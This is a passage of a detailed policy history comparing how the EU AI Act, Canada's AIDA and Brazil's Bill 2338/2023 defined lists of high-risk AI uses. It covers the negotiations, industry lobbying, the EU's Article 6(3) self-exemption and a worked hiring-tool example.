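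The Center for Data Innovation's *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) attacked the proposal as panic, arguing that chatbots mostly write recipes, poems and the like and pose little risk. Aleksandr Tiulkanov replied in *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* that the amendments as written would not have covered ChatGPT, because people who type into a chatbot know that a machine is answering and can review the text before using it. On this reading, the entry would have covered, for example, a service that writes news stories and publishes them automatically under invented bylines.

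Tiulkanov still disliked the ninth area because the Commission could have used the catch-all heading to list almost any new use without a vote to amend the law.

Opposition also came from within Parliament. Axel Voss of the European People's Party said the proposal would make many activities high-risk "that are not risky at all", according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that it should regulate applications, not the technology. By mid-April members of Parliament were rushing to rewrite their rules for generative AI. They settled on separate duties for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Providers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks. Those whose models generate content would also have to disclose that a machine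 produced it and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Foundation models were not high-risk by default under this scheme, and the ninth area disappeared. The opening sentence of the adopted annex still refers to "points 1 to 8a", although there is no point 8a, probably a remnant of the abandoned entry. In December 2022, the Council had instead proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only after an implementing act specified how.

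### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's requests are better documented than most because the Commission had to release its records. In June 2023, TIME magazine published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022 (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The company mainly asked that its general-purpose systems, such as the text model GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, not count as high-risk by default. It wrote that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Commission notes from a June 2022 meeting record the same concern.

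In the paper, OpenAI also asked legislators to remove the proposed entry on generated text and images that people might mistake for human work. It argued that the bill's labelling duties were enough, and that the entry might cover its models "inadvertently". This weakens Tiulkanov's view that ChatGPT was plainly out of scope, since the company with the most at stake was not sure. OpenAI also wanted AI that drafts job descriptions, or exam questions for a teacher to choose from, kept off the high-risk list, and it wanted providers to be able to update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long reassessment.

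Parliament's text met the first two requests. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had given its views at the request of EU policymakers and had supported the late creation of a separate category for foundation models.

The documents prove that OpenAI made the requests, but not that it caused the result. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while the entry came from Parliament, and Voss's party also opposed the entry. Members of Parliament did register four meetings with OpenAI in March 2023 alone. Most of what OpenAI said in those meetings is unknown, because members are not subject to freedom-of-information requests in the way the Commission is. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the company had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility".

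OpenAI's link to the exemption for minor aids is weaker still. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it removed systems that merely aid human decisions. That description fits the Council's accessory test better than Parliament's clause on harm. But on 22 September 2022 the Council's working party was already discussing its third compromise text, which contained the test, and the previous version had also included an accessory test. OpenAI's September paper may have encouraged the governments that favoured the test, but it is unlikely to have given them the idea.

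## The European compromise, 2023 to 2024

The Council and the European Parliament negotiated the final AI Act between June and December 2023. Both had already decided that some systems on the list should not count as high-risk, so they argued mainly over who would judge a system harmless, and by what test. They agreed on 25 listed uses, four more than the Commission had proposed, and on an exception, Article 6(3), that each provider applies to its own system. The drafts show what each side gave up, but the Council's notes from the talks do not record a direct trade of the longer list for the exception.

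### Five rounds of talks

The rounds on 14 June and 18 July dealt with priorities and the less controversial articles. Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, then proposed a compromise on the exception to the other governments in a Council of the EU note of 25 September. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt a system that met one of three conditions. The provider would have to record its reasoning and enter the system in a database, and authorities could make random checks. The compromise left out Parliament's plan to give authorities three months to object. According to the note, the one remaining disagreement was that Parliament wanted to change the conditions to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems.

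The note also combined the two chambers' lists. Spain asked the governments to give up the Council's exemptions for small firms in credit scoring and in life and health insurance, because the harm to a person's rights does not depend on the company's size. It left blank most entries tied to the disputes over bans and policing.

The negotiators met in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October but failed to agree on either the exception or the list. In Brussels on 24 October they agreed on the exception, which now had four conditions. *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis dated two days later, gives the agreed wording and reports that other issues remained open.

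One of those issues was how many practices to ban, which affected the length of the high-risk list. In a Council of the EU note of 24 November, Spain acknowledged that the member states had very little room to accept Parliament's bans. It proposed to accept a few narrow ones and to put the practices that stayed legal on the high-risk list. These were biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and the remote identification of people from recordings. Only the first two were additions, since the Commission's 2021 entry already covered identification from recordings. The Commission had similarly answered calls for bans in 2021 by listing the practices as high-risk.

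Spain also wrote that a deal was impossible without some form of fundamental rights impact assessment, which Parliament wanted from deployers of high-risk systems and the Council had left out. The negotiators agreed on a "light version", in the words of a Council of the EU note of January 2024. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for the listed credit and insurance purposes. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to carry out the assessment.

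The last round ran from 6 to 8 December and settled the remaining political disputes. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation 2024/1689.

### How a listed system escapes the high-risk class

Article 6(2) makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts any that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system needs to meet only one of the article's four conditions to qualify. The examples in the table come from recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, as reprinted in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

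| Condition in the final Act | September 2023 draft | Example in recital 53 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | The task also had to be "of low complexity" | Sorting incoming documents into categories; finding duplicate applications |
| (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | It confirms or improves an "accessory factor" of a human assessment without replacing the assessment | Improving the style of a document that a person has drafted |
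| (c) It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review | No such condition | Checking afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern |
| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a listed use | The same | Indexing, searching or translating files |

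Between September and October the conditions became looser, as Parliament had wanted. The negotiators dropped "of low complexity" and added condition (c).

The article does not state whether a provider could claim the exemption without meeting any of the four conditions, by arguing that its system is harmless. The better reading is that it could not. Article 6(6) lets the Commission add conditions if it has evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and the Commission would have little need for that power if such systems were already exempt.

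A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Neither chamber had this rule in its opening position, and it first appears in the September draft. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which defines it as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 changes kept this definition.

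This makes the exception much narrower than the four conditions alone would make it. A credit score evaluates a person's economic situation, and an insurer that prices a life policy with AI normally evaluates the customer's health, so providers of such systems can hardly ever use the exception. It is more useful for software that handles documents or checks procedures, in areas such as the courts, education and asylum applications.

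Parliament had used the phrase "materially influence" to widen several entries. During the talks, negotiators removed it from those entries and put a version of it into the exception, where it helps providers argue that their systems are not high-risk.

A provider that relies on the exception still has to document its assessment and register the system. In the September draft, the database entry included the names of the provider and the system, the system's purpose, the condition relied on and a short summary of the grounds. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that the public cannot see.

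Authorities can act only after the provider has decided that its system is exempt. The September draft set out the procedure, which became Article 80. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the system and can order the provider to bring it into compliance. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Parliament's penalty for misclassification had applied regardless of motive.

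### Three versions of a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells three tools to employers. One sorts the files that applicants send in by format. Another looks back over past hiring decisions and flags inconsistent ones. The last one scores candidates. For each tool the vendor has to work through the same steps:

1. Is the use on the list?
2. Does the tool profile people?
3. If not, does it meet at least one of the four conditions?
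4. If it does, has the vendor documented the assessment and registered the tool?

**The file sorter** puts PDFs, Word documents and scanned images into separate folders. If it follows a fixed rule written by a programmer, it is probably not AI, because the Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules set by people. If it instead uses a trained model to recognise badly labelled or scanned files, it is safest to treat it as listed, because the vendor sells it for recruitment. It does not profile anyone, since sorting by file format does not evaluate any aspect of the applicant. Condition (a) applies because sorting files is a narrow procedural task and closely resembles the recital's example of sorting incoming documents. The vendor writes down this reasoning, registers the tool and has none of the high-risk duties.

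A small change in the product could change the result. If the tool discarded every application in a format it could not read, it would be filtering applications, which is listed in the recruitment entry. The vendor could still describe the task as procedural, but would struggle to argue that the tool did not materially influence who was considered.

**The consistency checker** is the hardest case. After recruiters have decided whom to interview, it compares their decisions with the employer's earlier ones. It might flag, for example, that one office has begun rejecting applicants who lack a certificate the employer does not require. Condition (c) covers this use if the recruiters have finished their assessment and a person reviews each flag before anything changes. A tool that automatically moved a rejected applicant back to the interview list would not meet the condition.

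The profiling rule might still apply to the consistency checker. To flag a single rejection as inconsistent, the tool may have to evaluate the applicant by estimating how well they matched the people the employer usually interviews. If it reports that a particular recruiter is unusually harsh, it evaluates the recruiter's work and may also fall under the separate entry on monitoring workers. A vendor can reduce the risk by reporting only totals for each office or hiring criterion. However, the recital's example is a check on a single teacher's grading. If every comparison of that kind counted as profiling, condition (c) would cover almost nothing, so the legislators probably did not intend the rule to be that broad. The consistency checker is therefore likely to be exempt if it studies decisions, but high-risk if it re-assesses candidates.

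**The scoring tool** reads each CV and predicts how well the candidate would do the job. Evaluating candidates is on the list of high-risk uses, and predicting a person's performance at work is a standard case of profiling, so the tool is high-risk and the analysis ends at the second step. The vendor cannot rely on condition (d) by calling the score preparation for the recruiter's decision, even if recruiters promise to treat the score as a minor aid. Estonia had feared this argument when it criticised the Council's test for "purely accessory" outputs in 2022, and the profiling rule blocks it for tools that profile people.

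These are readings of the Act itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) summarises the further examples in the Commission's draft guidelines.

### The dispute over self-exemption

In a joint statement in September 2023, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations asked legislators to drop the exception and return to the Commission's text, under which every listed use was high-risk. They objected that developers with an interest in avoiding the rules would decide whether the rules applied to them. They also expected the exception to create legal uncertainty.

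Parliament's own lawyers also criticised the conditions, which negotiators called "filters". Euractiv reported on a legal opinion of 13 October, and Schmalenberger (2023) requested the document under the EU's access rules. According to *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which Parliament then published. An informal note does not commit the Legal Service as a formal opinion would. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reported that the leading members of Parliament revised the conditions after the criticism but kept the approach. The negotiators agreed on the exception eleven days after the date of the non-paper.

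Industry argued for the exception on the grounds that a closed list inevitably includes harmless systems. The Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan, in its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* of June 2023, supported Parliament's test because it thought only uses with a significant risk of harm should be covered, and because the test let a provider justify its view to a supervisory authority. It therefore accepted the procedure that gave an authority three months to object. For the employment entries, it recommended the Council's narrower wording. The final Act is more lenient towards providers than Lewiatan had asked for.

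Some critics continued to object to the list itself after the deal. The technology industry association CCIA promoted a study by Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, and reported its finding that the high-risk classification lacked adequate empirical support and that many provisions came from rushed political compromises. Ebers's *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* is milder, arguing that important provisions are not truly risk-based but that the Act contains the tools to correct this. The point about evidence is fair, since the Commission's staff acknowledged in 2021 that robust evidence of harm was scarce. But scarce evidence is also a reason for caution about the exception, because a provider has no better data than the Commission for showing that its system is harmless.

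The profiling rule resolves the campaigners' objection for the systems that worried them most, those that score or rank people. The objection remains for borderline products like the consistency checker, because the vendor can decide in doubtful cases that its own product is exempt, and an authority may never review that decision. The exception does not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers use it or how often authorities disagree.

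### From 21 uses to 25

The final Annex III keeps the eight areas from 2021. Its number of uses is closer to Parliament's 27 than to the Council's 19, although the Council won several arguments about wording. The 2024 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

| Area | 2021 | 2024 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 1 | 3 | Adds sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition |
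| Critical infrastructure | 1 | 1 | Adds critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | 2 | 4 | Adds deciding what level of education suits a person, and detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | 2 | 2 | Covers job adverts only if targeted, and task allocation only if based on behaviour or personal traits |
| Essential services | 3 | 4 | Adds life and health insurance; extends the emergency entry to classifying calls and patient triage |
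| Law enforcement | 7 | 5 | Drops deepfake detection and crime analytics; rewrites crime prediction |
| Migration and borders | 4 | 4 | Drops checks on travel documents; adds detecting and identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | 1 | 2 | Adds influencing elections and referendums |
| **Total** | **21** | **25** | |

**Recommender systems.** The negotiators dropped Parliament's entry on the recommender systems of very large social media platforms. They had not settled the question in September, and the Council's January summary of the deal does not include the entry. The Digital Services Act already requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems, which may have made the entry easy to give up.

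**Elections.** Parliament won this entry early. The September draft already contained its full wording.

For life and health insurance, the negotiators chose the Council's version, which covers risk assessment and pricing, over Parliament's, which covered decisions on eligibility. They dropped the Council's exemption for small insurers. Car and home insurance stayed off the list.

Parliament's version prevailed on credit scoring. The entry covers the scoring of individuals by lenders of any size but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank can use AI to flag a suspicious loan application without high-risk duties under this entry, even though the fraud check may also lead it to refuse the loan. Disputes over the line between credit scoring and fraud detection are likely, because a single model can use the same data for both. Since the profiling rule blocks the Article 6(3) exemption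 for nearly all credit tools, the fraud exclusion is lenders' main way to avoid high-risk duties.

**Public benefits.** The entry names health care, as Parliament wanted, but not housing, energy or internet access.

Parliament wanted to ban crime prediction based on profiling, while the Council wanted to keep it as a high-risk use. The negotiators agreed to ban only some of these systems. According to the Council of the EU, the Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. Systems that do not rely solely on profiling are high-risk. The negotiators also restored a separate entry to the high-risk list for estimating who might become a victim of crime, which Parliament had deleted along with crime prediction.

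Lie detectors for police and border authorities remain on the list, but only where EU or national law permits their use. The Council got crime analytics and travel document checks removed, although Parliament had wanted to keep both. Parliament secured the entry on identifying people at borders but not the one on forecasting migration.

The police also accepted extra conditions on one listed use, the remote identification of people from recordings. They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, which they can obtain up to 48 hours afterwards. They may not run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These duties are in addition to the ordinary high-risk rules, so uses on the same list can carry quite different obligations.

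### Adding and removing uses

Article 7 keeps the bill's conditions for adding a use by delegated act and now also lets the Commission modify uses (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). Parliament also wanted the Commission to be able to add whole areas, but the Council refused. The power to remove uses, which the bill lacked, follows the Council's wording. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

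To add a use to the list, the Commission compares its risk with that of the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses any significant risk, so a use that is merely less dangerous than the others must stay. A government or company that wants an entry deleted therefore has a hard case to make under Article 7, and may find it easier to ask legislators to amend the Act.

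The Commission weighs risk by eleven criteria, three more than in its 2021 bill. The new criteria are the nature and amount of the data, the system's autonomy together with a person's ability to override it, and the likely benefit to individuals and society. Both chambers had asked for benefits to be counted. A company can now argue that a use should be kept off the list, or removed from it, because it does more good than harm. The Council had suggested that the Commission be required to review the list every two years, but the September draft returned to the yearly review in the Commission's bill.

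The Commission can also propose new conditions for the exception in Article 6(3), or changes to existing ones, if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. If there is equally strong evidence that a condition must be removed to maintain protection, the Commission must delete it. No change may lower the overall level of protection. A new condition could take systems out of the high-risk class in all eight areas at once, whereas deleting an entry from the list of high-risk uses affects only that use.

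As in the bill, the Commission can add uses only under the eight existing headings. It could in theory restore Parliament's entry on recommender systems by delegated act, since one heading refers to democratic processes and the Commission might find that recommendations affect how people vote.

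## Canada: from no list to seven classes, 2022 to 2025

While the EU's Council and Parliament were arguing over individual entries in Annex III, Canada's government proposed an AI law with no list of high-impact uses. Bill C-27, tabled in June 2022, combined three proposed acts: a privacy law for businesses, a law creating a tribunal for privacy appeals, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government proposed a list of seven high-impact classes more than a year later, and the bill died before a committee voted on it.

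### Duties without a list

AIDA applied mainly to the private sector and excluded federal departments. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the 2022 text with the government's later changes. Under the 2022 text, a company responsible for an AI system had to assess whether the system was high-impact. If it was, the company had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister of any likely material harm. Breaking these rules was an offence, with a maximum fine of C$10 million or 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. A company could defend itself by proving due diligence.

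Most of the bill's duties applied only to high-impact systems, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) pointed out, but the cabinet was to define "high-impact" later by regulation. The bill's definition of AI did little to narrow the scope, because it covered machine learning "or another technique" for processing data about human activities.

The industry department, which had drafted the bill, tried to fill the gap in March 2023 with a companion document. It named seven factors that the government would consider when it wrote the regulations:

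- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the potential harm
- the scale of use
- harm that had already happened
- whether people could reasonably opt out
- differences in economic or social circumstances, or the age of the people affected
- whether another law already dealt with the risk

These criteria are close to those the European Commission used in 2021 to choose the entries for Annex III. The Commission also published the resulting list, but the Canadian department published only its criteria and four examples of systems that interested it: screening tools for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, and systems critical to health and safety. The document had no legal force. A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants could guess that the tool would be high-impact, but could not tell whether the regulations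 would exempt tools that only advise a recruiter.

Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of the committee that studied the bill, complained that the government had left everything except the penalties to regulation. In September 2023 a group of organisations and experts signed OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), addressed to the minister. The letter raised two concerns that a list of uses would not have answered. It called for AIDA to be taken out of Bill C-27, partly so that the committee would have time for the privacy provisions, and it objected to putting AI regulation entirely under the industry department, whose job is to support the industry.

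### A list by letter

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began its study on 26 September 2023, five months after the House referred the bill to it (*Evidence Number 086*, 2023). François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, appeared that day and announced amendments without supplying their text. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative member, complained that these amendments would "essentially define the bill" (transcript, openparliament.ca).

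The minister released the amendments in stages. In a letter of 3 October, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) described seven classes of high-impact use and proposed to delete the duty on companies to assess whether their systems were high-impact. On 17 October the committee formally demanded the draft amendments to the privacy part, and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) supplied them three days later. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's main business lobby, was still asking for the wording of the AI amendments on 23 November. The minister sent it on 28 November, seventeen months after introducing the bill.

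Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be placed in a class listed in the schedule at the end of the Act. The government's reasons in the table come from *Bill C-27*, a summary of the minister's letter by the law firm Fasken.

| Class in the November 2023 schedule | Government's reason | Nearest uses in the EU's final list |
|---|---|---|
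| 1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion, training and termination | AI can repeat existing bias in who sees adverts, how applicants rank and who advances | Recruitment; managing workers |
| 2. Whether to provide a service to a person, its type or cost, and who gets priority | AI might worsen historical bias | Public benefits; credit scoring; life and health insurance |
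| 3. Biometric identification, except to confirm identity with consent; assessing behaviour or state of mind | Prediction of behaviour on a large scale, with a risk of bias and psychological harm | Biometric identification; sorting by sensitive traits; emotion recognition |
| 4. Moderating content on online communications platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding its prominence | Effects on freedom of expression, for example when a system misreads a dialect or the context | None |
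| 5. Health care and emergency services, except uses covered by medical device law | Discrimination; health and safety | Emergency calls and patient triage; eligibility for health care benefits |
| 6. Decisions by courts or administrative bodies about a party to a case | Bias could damage people's rights and access to justice | Helping judges research, interpret and apply the law |
| 7. Helping peace officers to enforce the law | The strong effect of policing on people and communities | Law enforcement; some border uses |

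The last two classes covered tools for public bodies, although the law otherwise did not regulate government. In *ISED Minister Publishes Letter on Amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2023), the law firm Cassels reported the minister's explanation that AIDA would regulate the companies that made such systems, while public bodies already had to follow the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the 2019 federal directive on automated decisions.

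The amendments also replaced the definition of AI with one based on the OECD's, covering systems that use a model to make inferences. They set separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, whether or not those systems had a listed use. Unlike the duties for high-impact systems, these required an outside assessor to check compliance before a company first released the system.

### Who could change the schedule

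The cabinet, acting formally as the Governor in Council, could add, vary or delete a class or subclass by regulation. It had to take into account:

- the risk of adverse effects on the economy, society and individuals, including their health, safety and internationally recognised human rights
- how severe and widespread those effects were
- the social and economic circumstances of the people affected
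- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the uses adequately

This power was wider than the European Commission's, which can add uses only under the eight existing headings and must meet strict conditions to remove one. Canada's cabinet could have added a class on any subject or deleted the employment class, provided it had considered the four factors. The Chamber later asked for the effects on the economy, trade and innovation to be added to these factors, which would have given companies more arguments against a new class. Fasken thought the last of the four factors left it unclear when overlap with other laws would keep a new class off the list, since the government admitted that such laws already covered its first seven classes to some degree.

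After the self-assessment duty was deleted, companies still had to work out whether the rules applied to them, and no authority would classify each system before sale. A new AI and Data Commissioner could demand a company's assessment and then had to say in writing, with reasons, whether the Commissioner agreed with it. Because the bill had no equivalent of the EU's Article 6(3), a company whose system had a listed use could not avoid the rules by arguing that the system was harmless.

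### Objections to the seven classes

Most of the Chamber's objections appear in both its November letter and a longer brief of 1 March 2024. Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified together before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 7 February 2024 (*Evidence Number 109*, 2024). All four said that nobody had consulted them before the government tabled the bill, but they had many opportunities afterwards. A list that Champagne (2023) gave the committee covers 314 meetings on the bill and related issues between June 2022 and September 2023. Microsoft met officials or the minister's staff at least 14 times, and the bankers' and marketing associations about a dozen times each. Workday, which sells hiring software, had three meetings. The list also includes privacy regulators, many academics and a few civil liberties groups, but no trade union,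 although the first class concerned employment.

The main complaint, which applied to every class, was that the list was "not linked to any associated harms or materiality threshold", so that a trivial tool in a listed field would have the same duties as a dangerous one (Canadian Chamber of Commerce, 2024). This was a fair reading of the text, because five of the seven classes covered any use "in matters relating to" a subject. For example, the vendor of a tool that only sorts applicants' files by format would have had to argue that sorting files was not a matter relating to recruitment. The EU would probably exempt such a tool.

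**Employment.** Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services argued that using AI to find a face and blur the background in a video job interview was not a high-risk use. The Chamber went much further and asked for the class to cover only systems whose decisions no human reviews and which have a material legal or similarly significant effect. That would have excluded most hiring software, because the law would not have covered a tool if a recruiter looked over its ranking before choosing. The EU Council had dropped a similar test in 2022.

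In a March 2024 brief, the Chamber called the term "services" "incredibly broad" because it might include home maintenance and entertainment, and proposed limiting the class to government services. Banks, insurers and landlords would then have fallen outside it. But the same brief recommended basing the whole definition on consequential uses in housing, employment, credit, education, health care, criminal justice and insurance. To satisfy both requests, the government would have had to take private lending and insurance out of the services class and list them separately.

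The Chamber objected to the words "behaviour or state of mind" in the biometrics class. A headset that tracks a wearer's hands, or a camera that copies mouth movements onto an avatar, might count as assessing behaviour. The Chamber wanted the wording to cover only systems that identify a person's emotional state. This would have excluded the headset, but it might also have exempted a shop camera that predicts from people's movements who is about to steal.

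The sharpest dispute was over the class covering content moderation and search, which the Chamber wanted deleted. Meta's Rachel Curran told the committee that rules on what Canadians see online belonged in the separate online harms bill the government was preparing. When Perkins asked whether the class was a back door to regulating content, Curran said yes, though perhaps not a deliberate one. She also suggested that the class might cover a shop's automated ranking of camping gear. That seems unlikely, since the class concerned communications platforms, but the bill did not define "communications platforms", and the Chamber feared that the term could include a company's internal software.

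The government's explanations made matters worse by giving different aims. In writing, it said automated moderation might wrongly suppress speech. But according to openparliament.ca, a speaker at the committee's meeting of 8 April 2024 said the department's deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, had told industry groups that the aim was to tackle misinformation. The first aim would require platforms to avoid removing too much, while the second might require them to remove or demote more.

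The Chamber argued that no other jurisdiction treated these systems as high-impact. That was true of enacted laws, but when the Chamber first made the argument in November 2023, the European Parliament's proposal to list recommender systems as high-risk was still under negotiation. That proposal had been dropped by the time the Chamber repeated the argument in March.

Foster asked whether autocorrect would become high-impact when a peace officer used it to fill out a traffic violation. It arguably would have, because the schedule's policing class covered any AI that helped an officer perform law enforcement duties. The EU's list instead names particular police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence.

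Foster proposed leaving complicated health care cases to Health Canada, the existing regulator, and made the same argument for banks. Google's Jeanette Patell supported this approach and pointed to the United Kingdom, which relies on sector regulators.

### Was the list broader than the EU's?

The government had presented its amendments as a move towards the EU's AI Act. The Chamber replied that Canada's high-impact class was "materially broader" than the EU's high-risk class, and Microsoft's Amanda Craig cited a comparison by the law firm Osler that gave 11 examples of Canada going further. They were right about the classes that both lists shared. The EU lists credit scoring and two kinds of insurance, while Canada listed services in general. The EU also lets providers exempt harmless systems. But Canada's schedule had no class for critical infrastructure, education or elections, although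 some school admissions might have counted as services.

Some testimony also confused the list with the rest of the bill. Craig said that AIDA would treat a system for planning delivery routes like one for approving mortgages, and later explained that the concern was the broad definition of general-purpose systems. That definition covered systems designed for use in many fields, and a route planner is normally designed for only one. The law firm Gowling WLG concluded in *Details on proposed amendments to Canada's Bill C-27* that the changes would "greatly expand the scope" of the systems covered. That is hard to establish, because the 2022 text would have let the cabinet choose almost any scope. The amendments did put seven broad classes in the Act before the cabinet had written any regulations.

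### What companies wanted instead

The companies disagreed about the remedy. The Chamber wanted the certainty of a definition in the Act, rather than an open test that each company would have to interpret. It asked the government for a "much more precise set of high impact scenarios", which regulations could later extend. But it also asked for a requirement of material or legal impact, which would have brought back some of the uncertainty for every listed scenario.

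Curran, by contrast, called the original bill "quite good and quite workable" without some of the minister's amendments, because regulations could have followed international agreement on the details. Curran suggested combining a general threshold of material harm with a list of specific uses. Google also wanted a test of material harm. Craig accepted employment and education as useful examples of high-risk uses and wanted a clear threshold for adding others. Foster thought a single law for every sector was close to unworkable and called the attempt "a bit of a fool's errand".

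Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether elected legislators could legitimately define high impact differently from the industry. Foster said they could, but that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars and small companies should not have to spend that much on harmless systems. Foster did not say which systems cost that much to assess.

The minister's letters did not satisfy all critics of the original bill. On 28 November, the day Champagne sent the full text, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that AIDA still had no definition of a high-impact system and, even after the minister's letter, no criteria. This was no longer true of the amended text.

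### How the bill ended

In April 2024 the committee moved from hearing witnesses to amending the bill clause by clause. A senior official confirmed on 8 April that the members had the amendment adding the schedule, according to openparliament.ca (2024). But committees normally take clauses in order, and all of AIDA was in clause 39, so the members had to finish the new privacy law in clause 2 first. They disagreed about parts of that law, including the proposed tribunal, and never reached the AI clause.

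On 24 April 2024, in the *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back* (2024), organisations and experts repeated their demand to separate AIDA from the bill and described the committee's study as "hasty, confusing, and rushed". The government kept AIDA in the bill. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed both the bill and the online harms bill introduced in February 2024.

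Nobody voted the list down, so the direct cause of its failure was lack of time. Second reading took ten months and the committee waited another five to start, so nearly half of the bill's time in Parliament had passed before the first witness spoke. After April 2024, the privacy provisions delayed the AI part more than the list did, because they came first and members were still arguing over them. The four platforms objected to the classes, but none of them asked the committee in February to abandon the bill. Meta and Microsoft agreed that it should move quickly, provided that members corrected the amendments. The rights groups demanded the removal of AIDA, which would also have separated the list from the privacy dispute.

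The government still lost time because the 2022 text had no list. The committee spent the autumn of 2023 asking for amendments, and companies could not comment on exact wording until the end of November. If the original bill had included the seven classes, the government would have heard most of the objections a year earlier. Those objections might still have been unresolved in January 2025, because including the list would not have moved AIDA ahead of the privacy law.

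After the April 2025 election, Mark Carney's new government appointed Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. In June, Solomon said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. That autumn it set up a task force to advise on a new AI strategy, but it did not reintroduce AIDA in 2025. Companies were left with existing privacy and human rights law and a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the government had announced in September 2023. When a member asked the four platforms in February 2024 whether they had adopted the code, none said it had. Curran said Meta had asked to join and had been told that the code was only for Canadian companies.

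## Brazil: the Senate's list and the stalled Chamber vote, 2022 to 2026

Brazil's Senate had a draft list of high-risk uses in December 2022, ten months before Canada's industry minister proposed one. The Chamber of Deputies had earlier sent Bill 21/2020 to the Senate, with ten articles of principles that left the detail to sector regulators. Senators feared that this bill was too weak and moving too fast, according to The Brazilian Report (2023), an English-language news site, and the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led the commission through 2022. In May 2023, Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, filed Bill 2338/2023, based largely on the commission's draft. The Senate passed it in December 2024 with a narrower list, and the Chamber has yet to vote on it.

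### Fourteen uses

Article 17 of the bill as filed named fourteen purposes that would make an AI system high-risk. The English text is in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Twelve of the fourteen have a counterpart in the European Commission's 2021 list, which served as a model:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- access to essential services and benefits
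- credit rating
- emergency dispatch
- the courts
- biometric identification
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or become a victim of crime
- crime analytics
- judging evidence and predicting offences in investigations
- migration and border control

The other two were autonomous vehicles that might injure people and "applications in the area of health". The EU had left cars and medical devices to product law.

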